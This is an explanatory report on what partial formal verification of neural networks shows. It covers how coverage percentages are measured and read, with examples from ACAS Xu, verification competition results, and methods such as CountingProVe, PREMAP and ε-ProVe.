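# Partial verification coverage as a safety claim for AI systems

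## What does it mean to verify only part of a system?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Chip designers and software engineers have long relied on it, and over roughly the last decade researchers have adapted it to neural networks, the trained functions inside most current AI systems. The program that searches for the proof, called a verifier, often finds one for some of the inputs a system can receive and reaches no conclusion about others. Engineers then report how much was proved, usually as a percentage.

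Two neural networks that turn sensor readings into steering commands can both be "verified on 95% of inputs" and still differ in almost everything a passenger would care about, because the claim doesn't specify what was proved or how coverage was measured. The proof might show that the controller avoids collisions, or only that its output stays steady when the sensors are a little noisy. The "inputs" could be every combination of numbers the sensors can transmit, only the combinations that occur in real driving, or a file of test cases. The 95% could be a share of the volume of the input space, of recorded situations or of separate proof attempts. On the other 5%, the controller may have been shown to fail, or the verifier may have run out of time.

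### Properties and the answers a verifier gives

A verifier proves that a network has some property. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines a property as a precondition, which picks out a set of inputs, and a postcondition on the outputs. A network f has the property if f(x) meets the postcondition for every x that meets the precondition.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One prototype consists of 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five measurements (the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) specifies ten properties for these networks. One property has the precondition that the intruder is directly ahead and the postcondition that the network does not advise "clear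 of conflict".

A precondition is easy to write for a system whose inputs are five flight measurements, but hard to write for one whose inputs are photographs. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, points out that a range of pixel values defines the set of all possible images, but natural images are a far smaller subset that nobody knows how to specify. Anyone who claims to have verified a vision system on "its inputs" has had to substitute some other set for the natural images.

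A verifier may prove a property, refute it with a counterexample, or leave it undecided. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition, and anyone can check it by running the network on it. Katz and colleagues got all three results. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. They proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Another requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory under similar conditions, and they found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks they tried. The behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. So a refutation shows that a system breaks the property as written, but someone still has to judge whether the breach is dangerous.

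A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, proves or disproves every property. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute a set that is guaranteed to contain all the possible outputs, usually along with some impossible ones, and check whether that larger set meets the postcondition.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how loose bounds can leave a true property undecided. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let a network compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, then z = y₁ + y₂. The x₂ terms cancel, so z = 2x₁, which is at most 2. A verifier that keeps only an interval for each quantity finds that y₁ and y₂ both lie between −2 and 2, treats them as unrelated, and concludes that z lies between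 −4 and 4. If the postcondition is that z stays below 3, this verifier leaves it undecided even though it is true. A verifier that keeps the formulas for y₁ and y₂ proves it immediately. Complete verifiers handle such cases by splitting the problem into smaller pieces and computing tighter bounds on each, until they settle every piece or run out of time.

An undecided verdict therefore depends partly on the verifier, and the yearly competition between these tools gives an idea of how much. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a main track of 3,373 instances, each consisting of a property, a network and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 of them (59%). Given the same instances, SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that tries a quick search for counterexamples and then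 an incomplete proof method, proved 544 (16%). SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor, so the difference in method does not explain the whole gap.

In the same results, the word "verified" is easy to misread. The report lists 3,164 "instances verified" for the winner, or 94%, but that total counts every instance the tool settled, including 1,182 where it established that the property fails.

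Even if a verification algorithm is sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. The organisers counted one wrong or unsupported answer from the winner, 94 from the tool in fourth place, and 955 from an early prototype that finished last. Katz and colleagues used ordinary rounded arithmetic in their verifier for speed, so they did not claim guaranteed soundness.

### Why passing tests is different

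A test runs the system on one input. A proof over a region covers every input in the region, including those nobody thought of trying. A toy network shows what this can amount to. It has a single input x between 0 and 1 and three units of the kind known as ReLU, which pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. It computes

f(x) = 500 × [ReLU(x − 0.422) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.424) + ReLU(x − 0.426)]

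and the postcondition is that the output stay below 0.5. An engineer tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and all 101 tests return exactly 0. But between 0.422 and 0.426 the output climbs to 1 and drops back again, and from 0.423 to 0.425 it breaks the requirement. Choosing the 101 test points at random would hardly help: they would all miss that strip about 82% of the time.

Suppose a verifier divides the range into ten equal slices. On nine of them, the three units are either all off or all on, so the output is exactly 0 and the proof is immediate. In the remaining slice, from 0.4 to 0.5, the verifier finds a counterexample at 0.424. The nine slices make up the certified region, the set of inputs on which the verifier has proved the property, and the other slice is the uncertified remainder. "Verified on 90% of inputs" would be a true report, but it would also be true of a network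 that fails throughout the uncertified slice, while this one fails on a fiftieth of it. The counterexample shows a failure only at 0.424, so the verifier would have to divide the slice further to check the rest.

The same difference arose at full scale in the ACAS Xu work. Earlier certification had put the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the neural-network version because it responds to a continuous range of measurements, so it can give a wrong advisory for measurements between those simulated. Papernot makes the general point that machine-learning research measures expected performance, while security requires guarantees about the worst case. Neither replaces the other. A thousand tests drawn from real use help an engineer estimate how often the system fails, which a proof over some region of inputs does not do by itself.

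### Four ways of being partial

The opening claim is about a share of inputs, but a proof can also fall short of the whole system along other lines:

- It may cover some inputs: an image classifier provably keeps its label under every slight alteration of one photograph, and other photographs remain unexamined.
- It may cover some states or time steps: a robot provably hits nothing in its first 20 moves, and the twenty-first is open.
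- It may cover some properties: a collision-avoidance network provably never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is dead ahead, but it might still advise turning the wrong way.
- It may cover some components: the proof concerns the network that picks the turn and leaves out the sensor that measures the distance.

Different kinds of partial verification can overlap, so a gap in components can also be a gap in inputs. The ACAS Xu threshold property has been proved for 41 of 45 networks, which leaves four components without a proof. But each network handles a different combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. For the system as a whole, the property is therefore unproved in four sets of flight situations.

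Proofs that cover every state exist for small systems. Ladner and colleagues describe cersyve, a group of benchmark control tasks with two to six state variables, in which a safety property must hold everywhere in a bounded state space. According to its proposers, most other benchmarks cover only small neighbourhoods of particular data samples or part of the state space.

### Why verification of neural networks stops short

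A ReLU unit is either on or off. Once a verifier fixes the state of every unit, the network becomes a linear function, and checking a property of a linear function is easy. But a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

Clever search usually avoids most of the work of verifying a network, but probably not always. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also quickly solve many other problems for which researchers have sought fast methods for decades. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the original proof,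 then showed that the problem remains NP-complete even for networks with one layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves NP-completeness for an even narrower question, whether a two-layer network ever outputs a positive number.

Verification also takes more computation as the number of inputs and layers grows. The naive method lists every region of the input space on which the network is linear. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer, the number of regions grows like n^((ℓ−1)d). A two-layer network with 100 hidden units has on the order of 10¹⁰ regions for five inputs and 10²⁰ for ten, and adding a third layer doubles the exponent. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that the naive method is essentially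 optimal in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems.

All of this concerns worst cases, and verification is easier in practice. The 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Problems of that size can be attempted because the preconditions are narrow, such as changes to a few pixels of one picture. A property left undecided is still decidable in the logician's sense, because a complete verifier would eventually reach an answer.

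The verifier runs out of time more often on some networks than on others. In one experiment that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about whether an image classifier keeps its label under small changes to a picture. It left 2,994 of them, about 5%, unanswered. The share was 6.6% for one network and 14.3% for a wider version of the same design. When larger changes to the picture were allowed, it was 1.3% for both.

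Memory also limits what can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the weights of a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes, before counting the memory the verifier itself needs. When they split the computation across two processors to save memory, the bounds stayed sound but became looser. On the deepest network they tried, the bounds were off by more than 700, so they proved almost nothing.

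### Who has to decide on the figure

In chip design, sign-off is the formal declaration that engineers have verified a design enough to manufacture it. The conference paper *sign off with bounded formal verification proofs* describes it as a department's commitment to having reached a measurable level of completeness. The declaration is formal because changes become exponentially more expensive as a design approaches tapeout, when it is sent to be manufactured. Sign-off does not always require complete proof. *A Coverage-Driven Formal Methodology*, a paper from Intel, reports that it is not unusual to sign off with a small percentage of the proofs bounded, meaning that they rule out failure only within a certain number of steps from the start.

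Other safety-critical industries make the decision using a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in the safety frameworks for their most capable models, although Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have adopted the name without following the method as closely. In a safety case for the steering controller, "verified on 95% of its inputs" would be one piece of evidence for a larger claim about the vehicle. Whoever approves the vehicle would still need a reason to accept the other 5%, such as a simpler backup controller that takes over whenever the sensor readings leave the certified region.

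## How is the certified part of an input space measured?

Engineers need to know where the certified region lies as well as how big it is, because a backup controller that takes over outside the region has to check every sensor reading against it. An ordinary verifier provides neither piece of information. The standard method, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes it, stops at the first real counterexample, so it gives the same answer for a network that fails at a single point and one that fails almost everywhere.

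### Splitting the input space into boxes

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, go on splitting after the first counterexample. Their algorithm starts with one box that contains every input the precondition allows, and it uses a complete verifier to answer two questions about the box:

1. Does any input in the box break the postcondition? If not, the whole box is safe.
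2. Does any input in the box meet the postcondition? If not, the whole box is unsafe.

If the box contains both safe and unsafe inputs, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the questions for each half. It finishes when every remaining box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The safe boxes make up the certified region, and the unsafe boxes make up the refuted region. The violation rate is the unsafe share of the original box, and the safe rate is the safe share. Marzari and colleagues call the problem of counting the violations "#DNN-Verification".

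The worked example is a small network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1. The postcondition is that the output is never negative. At the input (1, 0) the output is −5, so an ordinary verifier would report a failure and stop. If each input is limited to two decimal places, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible points. Of these, 8,951 break the postcondition, a violation rate of 87.7%, and the other 1,250 are safe.

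Three cuts are enough to produce these numbers. Suppose the first cut splits the first input at 0.5, and the upper half, with 51 × 101 = 5,151 points, is entirely unsafe. The second cut splits the lower half at 0.5 on the second input, and suppose the upper part, with 50 × 51 = 2,550 points, is unsafe too. The third cut, at 0.25 on the first input, divides the remaining mixed box of 50 × 50 points into a safe box and an unsafe box of 1,250 points each. The unsafe boxes contain 5,151 + 2,550 + 1,250 = 8,951 points in total. Even this short run takes 13 calls to the verifier, because six of the seven boxes need two calls and the safe box needs only the first. Each call is a full verification problem.

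Rounding the inputs guarantees that the splitting ends. On a continuous range, the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs rarely coincides with a cut. The one-input toy network described earlier fails from 0.423 to 0.425, and repeated halving of the range from 0 to 1 never lands exactly on either number, so a small interval around each always contains both safe and unsafe inputs. With one input this hardly matters, because after 20 halvings the two mixed intervals cover about two millionths of the range. With more inputs, the boundary is a surface and runs through far more boxes. If the algorithm halves each of five inputs ten times, it creates 2⁵⁰ boxes, and a surface that crosses the whole space passes through roughly 2⁴⁰ of them, or about a trillion.

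### Why exact counting is so hard

Even deciding whether a ReLU network has any violation is NP-complete. Counting the violations belongs to the class #P, which covers counting how many solutions exist, while NP covers only deciding whether there is one. The #P-complete problems are the hardest in #P, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all the others.

Marzari and colleagues proved that counting violations is #P-complete by reusing the construction from Katz and colleagues' earlier NP-completeness proof. The construction turns a logical formula into a network so that each assignment that makes the formula true corresponds to exactly one violating input. Counting violating inputs is therefore at least as hard as counting the formula's solutions, which Leslie Valiant proved to be #P-complete in 1979.

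Approximating the number of violations with a guarantee is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any, because a method that is always within a factor of two of the true count must return zero exactly when there are none. Practical methods therefore have to give up more than a little precision.

### CountingProVe and the ACAS Xu results

CountingProVe, from the same paper, counts the violations in one small box exactly and scales up the result. It samples some violating inputs, finds their median along one input dimension and cuts there, so that about half the violations should lie on each side. It then keeps one side at random. After enough cuts, the remaining box is small enough to count exactly in a fraction of a second. Each violation has a ½ chance of surviving each cut, so multiplying the final count by 2ˢ after s cuts gives the right total on average.

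A single estimate may still be far too high. To guard against this, CountingProVe divides each estimate by 2^β, where β is a small positive number, so that the average estimate is 2^(−β) times the true rate. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. Each estimate therefore exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). CountingProVe repeats the procedure t times and reports the smallest estimate as its lower bound, which is too high only if all t estimates are. The probability of that is at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, as in the experiments, this limit is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. The limit holds wherever the cuts are placed, although badly placed cuts make the lower bound looser.

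Running CountingProVe again with the postcondition reversed gives a lower bound on the safe rate, and subtracting that from 100% gives an upper bound on the violation rate. Each bound holds with a probability of at least 99.2%, so both hold with a probability of at least 98.4%. This is slightly below the 99% that Marzari and colleagues state for the whole interval.

They tried the method on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Ladner and colleagues explain that the benchmark has 186 instances because four of its ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each. When the benchmark was new, verification took between seconds and days, and some instances never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. The property holds in 139 instances and fails in 47. When a property fails, a tool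 earns full marks by producing one counterexample.

Counting the failures is another matter. Marzari and colleagues took the property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory, which most of the networks break, and they ran an exact counter for 24 hours on each of five such networks. It finished on none of them. CountingProVe took about four hours per network and returned these intervals:

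| ACAS Xu network | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.45% to 5.01% |
| 2.3 | 1.23% to 4.21% |
| 2.4 | 0.74% to 3.43% |
| 2.5 | 1.67% to 4.10% |
| 2.7 | 2.35% to 5.22% |

These figures are more informative than five counterexamples because they show that each network fails on a small but measurable part of the region. But all five intervals contain 3%, so they can't be used to rank the networks, although Marzari and colleagues propose counting as a way to choose the safest of several models. The researchers also suggest reading the violation rate as the probability of an unsafe action, which is correct only if every input in the region is equally likely.

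### PREMAP and certified polytopes

Boxes fit a slanted boundary badly. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses polytopes, which are regions with flat faces at any angle. The preimage is the set of all inputs for which the network gives an acceptable output. The PREMAP tool under-approximates this set with polytopes that lie entirely inside it.

Suppose the output y₁ has to be at least as large as y₂. Within a given box, PREMAP finds a linear function of the inputs that never exceeds y₁ − y₂. Wherever this function is zero or more, y₁ − y₂ is too, so the requirement holds. The points where the function equals zero form a plane through the box, and PREMAP certifies everything on the positive side of it. If there are several requirements, each has its own plane, and the certified polytope is the part of the box on the positive side of all of them.

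In one example, a network assigns each position in a 2 × 2 square to one of four parking lots. Lot 1 is the corner where both coordinates are at most 1. PREMAP's first bound for "lot 1 scores at least as high as lot 2" is

−4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98 ≥ 0.

The left side is 1.42 at the point (0.5, 0.5), which settles the comparison with lot 2. It is −0.23 at (0.9, 0.5), which does not settle it, even though that point is also in lot 1. Bounds are tighter on smaller boxes, so PREMAP splits the box and computes new bounds for the parts. Each time, it splits where it estimates that the most preimage is missing. The user can stop it at any point, and the polytopes it has found are valid.

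Covering only part of the preimage takes far less time than computing all of it. On the parking networks, a method that computes the exact preimage took 3,175 seconds on average and needed 13 polytopes. PREMAP covered 94.5% of the preimage with four polytopes in 1.1 seconds. On VCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision, the exact method took 6,363 seconds, while PREMAP covered 91% in 11 seconds.

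Zhang and colleagues use these regions to prove what they call quantitative properties. Let I be a region of inputs, O a set of acceptable outputs and p a proportion. The network has the property (I, O, p) if

vol(preimage of O within I) / vol(I) ≥ p.

The certified polytopes lie inside the preimage, so their total volume can stand in for the numerator without overstating it. They tested three scenarios with p = 0.9:

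- In VCAS, the other aircraft is below and descending while one's own aircraft climbs, and the right advisory is "clear of conflict". PREMAP certified 90.8% of the region in 5.6 seconds.
- A controller balancing a pole on a cart should push left. PREMAP certified 90.0% in 12.1 seconds.
- A lunar lander is descending fast and should fire its main engine. PREMAP certified 90.0% in 429 seconds.

PREMAP stops as soon as it reaches its coverage target, so these percentages show how much of the input space it certified before stopping. The controllers may well be correct on the remaining 10% too.

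Most of the other percentages in the paper are "coverage ratios", which have a different denominator. A coverage ratio divides the certified volume by the volume of the preimage, which PREMAP estimates by sampling. It therefore measures how much of the correct behaviour PREMAP certified, and a network that is usually wrong can still have a high one. For lot 1 in the parking example, the coverage ratio is 95.7%, but lot 1 is only a quarter of the square, so the certified polytopes cover about 24% of the input region. That is acceptable here because the network should choose other lots elsewhere. If the output were "safe", though, the same coverage would leave about three quarters of the inputs without a safety proof.

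PREMAP proves every polytope, but computing a polytope's exact volume takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues describe their quantitative guarantees as exact, and the volumes can be added because the polytopes do not overlap. However, the published algorithm uses a routine named "EstimateVolume" when it compares the total with p. If that routine samples, "at least 90%" is an estimate, even though the polytopes are proved.

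The difference matters most near 100%. In one test, the verifier α,β-CROWN spent 267 seconds without determining whether a network keeps its label for a handwritten digit when every pixel may change by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 3 seconds, PREMAP produced two polytopes that covered 100% of the allowed changes, "up to sampling error". This does not prove that the label never changes. If N random points all fall inside the polytopes, the uncovered part is probably smaller than about 3/N of the region, but it may still exist and contain a failure.

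### Regions that pass random tests

ε-ProVe does without a verifier. In this method, which Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, introduced, the computer splits the input space into boxes as before but judges each box by running the network on n random inputs from it. If all n outputs are safe, it labels the box safe. If all are unsafe, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise it cuts the box and tries again, down to a minimum width ε.

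If less than a fraction R of a box is safe, each random input from it is safe with probability below R, and n independent inputs are all safe with probability below Rⁿ. If all n inputs are safe, the box passes, and we can say with confidence 1 − Rⁿ that at least a fraction R of it is safe. For R = 0.995 and 99% confidence, 0.995ⁿ must be at most 0.01, so n must be at least ln 0.01 / ln 0.995 ≈ 918.7, which rounds up to 919 inputs. The 99% confidence describes the procedure, which would pass a box that is less than 99.5% safe at most 1% of the time.

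Marzari and colleagues work with the reachable set, the range of outputs that a network can produce from a box of inputs. They estimate this range from the smallest and largest outputs in a sample of n inputs and apply a theorem that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. With confidence 1 − Rⁿ, at least a fraction R of further inputs will give an output no smaller than the sampled minimum. They arrange the network so that an output of zero or more means "safe". If the sampled minimum is not negative, at least R of the box is safe with that confidence, and the required n is again 919. The formula covers only one end of the range at a time. Covering both would take a larger sample, but the "safe" label depends only on the minimum.

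A run that tests thousands of boxes has thousands of chances to be wrong, so each box needs a stricter test. For an overall confidence of 99.9% and R = 99.5%, a run with one box would need 1,379 samples. Marzari and colleagues calculate that 3,250 per box are enough for up to 10,000 boxes, and they used 3,500. The number of samples needed per box grows slowly with the number of boxes because the chance of error shrinks exponentially with n.

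Even so, a box that passes may contain failures. The toy network fails on 0.2% of its range, so the safe share is 99.8%, above R = 99.5%. If ε-ProVe tested the whole range as one box with 919 samples, there would be about a 16% chance that every sample missed the defect. It would then label the range safe and its guarantee would still hold, whereas a sound verifier could never report that range as proved.

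The group measured ACAS Xu network 2.1 on the same property in three ways. CountingProVe took 246 minutes to place the violation rate between 0.45% and 5.01%. ε-ProVe took 27 seconds, on a different computer, and returned 2,462 boxes that cover 97.47% of the region. Since up to 0.5% of each box may be unsafe, the guaranteed safe share of the region is about 97.0%. Running the network on a million random inputs took 0.6 seconds and gave a safe rate of 99.25%, with a sampling error of about 0.02 percentage points.

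Plain sampling is the fastest and most precise of the three methods for an engineer who needs only the rate. But it cannot show where the safe inputs are, and the backup controller needs that information. ε-ProVe maps the safe inputs with a small error allowance, while a verifier can map them with no error allowance.

The map is easier to use if it consists of a few large boxes. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues found in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) that ε-ProVe tends to produce many fragments and can run out of memory in complex cases. Their newer method, RF-ProVe, trains a set of decision trees on sampled inputs. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps those in which every sampled input was acceptable. If a box has too few samples, RF-ProVe draws n = ln δ / ln R new inputs from it, where δ is the permitted chance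 of error, and discards the box if any new input fails.

The boxes from different trees can overlap, so adding their volumes would count some inputs twice. RF-ProVe instead estimates the coverage rate by drawing new random inputs and computing the share of acceptable ones that fall in at least one box. If 950 out of 1,000 acceptable inputs do, the estimated rate is 95%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. The denominator is the preimage, as with PREMAP's coverage ratio.

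### Three kinds of coverage figure

A reader who sees "95% covered" needs to know whether the property was proved or only tested on that part of the input space, and whether the size of that part was calculated or estimated by sampling.

| Kind of figure | Example | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proved region, exact volume | Recursive splitting with a complete verifier | Nothing, if the verifier works correctly |
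| Proved region, sampled volume | PREMAP's coverage ratios | The percentage may be slightly off, but every input in the region is safe |
| Statistically safe region | ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe | The region may contain failures, up to a stated share and with a stated confidence |

In this report, a statistically safe region does not count as certified, because no verifier has proved the property on it. CountingProVe and plain sampling fit none of these rows because they give a rate without identifying a region.

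Sampling error in a volume estimate is usually harmless and easy to reduce, because taking a hundred times as many samples makes it ten times smaller. Failures inside the certified region are more serious if someone is looking for them. An attacker who can choose the inputs can target the unsafe part of a box, even though it makes up less than 0.5% of the box.

### How far each method scales

Exact measurement is impractical even for small networks. Marzari and colleagues needed between 196 and 234 minutes for an exact count on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. With five inputs, the exact counter did not finish in 24 hours. CountingProVe took about two hours with five inputs and five hours with ten.

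Proving a property on an entire space scales a little further, because the verifier doesn't have to trace the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. The cersyve benchmark covers whole state spaces of two to six dimensions. Each of its networks combines a controller, a model of the system it controls and a safety certificate, a function that marks some states as safe. The verifier has to show that every marked state respects the safety constraint and that the system never leaves the marked states. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 12 instances in 2026, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entry, found all six counterexamples but none of the proofs. The networks are tiny, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

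PREMAP can work with hundreds of inputs if the region is small. For a picture of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, Zhang and colleagues let every pixel change by up to 0.09 and reached a coverage ratio of 75% in 366 seconds. When they let an 8 × 7 patch in one corner change freely, the ratio was only 21% after 677 seconds. Larger regions take more computation even with few inputs. For a controller that guides one aircraft into formation with another, widening the range of one input from 0.2 to 0.6 raised the number of polytopes from 211 to 677 and the time from 183 to 590 seconds.

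Statistical methods only have to run the network, so its internal structure matters much less. Marzari and colleagues applied ε-ProVe to a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs and mapped 64.7% of the region as safe in about a minute, while plain sampling estimated that 67.6% was safe. The share of the safe region that ε-ProVe is guaranteed to find shrinks quickly as inputs are added. If the true safe region consists of boxes at least k times as wide as ε, the guaranteed share is at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ, where d is the number of inputs. For k = 20, that is 59% with five inputs and 10% with 22.

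Some competition tools also rely on sampling. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, has a mode for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, reports that a property holds if its search of sampled outputs finds no violation. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". On ACAS Xu, SobolBox reported 115 properties as holding and made no known mistakes. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, the leading tools found 12 violations, while SobolBox found ten and gave two wrong answers. The results still list its other positive answers under "verified", alongside real proofs.

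An approximate map is less risky during training, provided that a sound verifier checks the finished certificate and can catch failures the map missed. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses approximate enumeration with probabilistic coverage guarantees while training safety certificates, to reduce rounds of verification and retraining.

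## What is the percentage a percentage of, and what does it say about failure?

A hypothetical controller decides when a car should brake. Its only input is the gap to the vehicle ahead, from 0 to 200 metres, and a verifier has proved that it brakes correctly whenever the gap is more than 10 metres. The certified region is 190 of the 200 metres, so the verification coverage is 95%. But if the car spends 30% of its operating time in queues, with less than 10 metres in front of it, the proof covers only 70% of its operating time.

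Both figures are correct, but neither follows from the proof alone, because someone has to choose the reference set, the full set of cases that the certified region is measured against. If the engineers fit a sensor with a range of 400 metres and extend the proof to the longer gaps, coverage rises to 97.5%, although nothing has improved in the queue. The extra cases are easy, because a car 300 metres behind another rarely needs to brake.

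The percentage also depends on how someone chooses to measure the size of the input space. Suppose that instead of a distance, the controller receives the angle that the vehicle ahead, 1.8 metres wide, takes up in a camera's view. The angle is about 0.5° at 200 metres, 10.3° at 10 metres and 180° when the gap is zero. The proof covers the same situations as before, but they now span 9.8° out of 179.5°, so coverage falls from 95% of the input space to 5%.

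Weighting inputs by the operating distribution, which describes how often each input occurs in use, avoids this dependence on units. The car spends 70% of its time in the certified region whether the sensor reports metres or degrees. The engineers still have to say what they are counting. If nine journeys in ten include a queue, which is outside the certified region, the proof covers 70% of driving time but only 10% of journeys from start to finish.

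### Certified accuracy

Nobody knows how to specify the set of natural images, so researchers build a reference set out of examples. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, take a small neighbourhood around each test image, containing every image whose pixel values all lie within ε of the original's. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that the label stays the same throughout the neighbourhood.

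This share is a lower bound, because some neighbourhoods have the property although the verifier cannot prove it. An attack algorithm that searches each neighbourhood for a counterexample gives an upper bound, because it can't find one where none exists. For any property of this kind, then,

share proved ≤ share that has the property ≤ share with no counterexample found.

Qin and colleagues measured the first gap on a small problem. A network predicts the motion of a pendulum with friction, and the property to be verified is that the predicted energy never increases. The state has only three variables, so they could also check a fine grid of more than 239,000 points. With a neighbourhood radius of 0.02, the grid check confirmed the property in the neighbourhoods of 73.98% of the test points, and their much faster verifier proved it for 70.00%. At a radius of 0.06, the difference was 22.05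 percentage points.

Ladner and colleagues give certified accuracies for the six image classifiers on which α,β-CROWN left about 5% of its 60,000 questions unanswered. A researcher had trained these classifiers to be easy to verify. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. An ε of 2/255 means each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to two steps. Each percentage is a share of 10,000 test images. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, giving the highest possible value of the true figure.

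| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Certified + timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
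| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The first network labels 83.54% of the test images correctly. The verifier proved 66.04% robust and ran out of time on 6.58%, which leaves 10.92% that the network labels correctly but mislabels after a small alteration. The wide network in the second row may well be more robust, even though its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, compared with 66.04% to 72.62% for the first network.

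The 66.04% is a share of 10,000 photographs, and none of these percentages is a share of all possible images. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. If each can move by up to two steps in either direction, the photograph has a neighbourhood of up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, altered versions, and a single proof covers all of them. But there are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible images of that size, and the 6,604 neighbourhoods that the verifier proved for the first network contain roughly one in 10⁵²⁴⁷ of them. Nearly all the rest are coloured noise that no camera will ever record, so the tiny fraction is no cause for alarm.

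If those photographs are a random sample of what the classifier will see in use, 66.04% also estimates how often the verifier would succeed on a new photograph, give or take about one percentage point. A new photograph has no proof until someone runs the verifier on it. Even then, the proof would show only that the label is stable, because the correct label is still unknown.

Certified shares can still help an engineer choose between networks. Qin and colleagues trained two pendulum networks with similar accuracy on test data. Within a radius of 0.06 around each test point, they could verify the energy property for 64.16% of the points with one network and 34.53% with the other. When each network predicted 200 steps ahead, the first network's predicted pendulum stayed much closer to the simulated one and came to rest, while the second's kept swinging. One pair of networks is weak evidence,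 but their test accuracy had not shown this difference.

### Volume with hundreds of inputs

The quantitative properties that Zhang and colleagues prove are shares of volume, which is easy to interpret when the inputs are two coordinates in a car park. It is much harder for images. Take a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels and let each of the 784 pixels change by up to ε. The allowed images form a cube in 784 dimensions with sides of length 2ε. Raising ε from 0.06 to 0.07 makes each side 7/6 as long, so it multiplies the volume by

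(7/6)⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁵².

A verifier that proves the property for every change up to 0.06 has therefore covered about 3 × 10⁻⁵³ of the larger cube. That rounds to 0%, although the proof may cover most of the noise that a real camera adds.

The opposite error is more dangerous. A certified region could include all of the larger cube except the smaller cube in the middle. Its coverage would be 100% to fifty decimal places, yet there would be no proof for any mild alteration of the image. Sampling could not reveal this gap, since it would take around 10⁵² random points to hit the smaller cube once.

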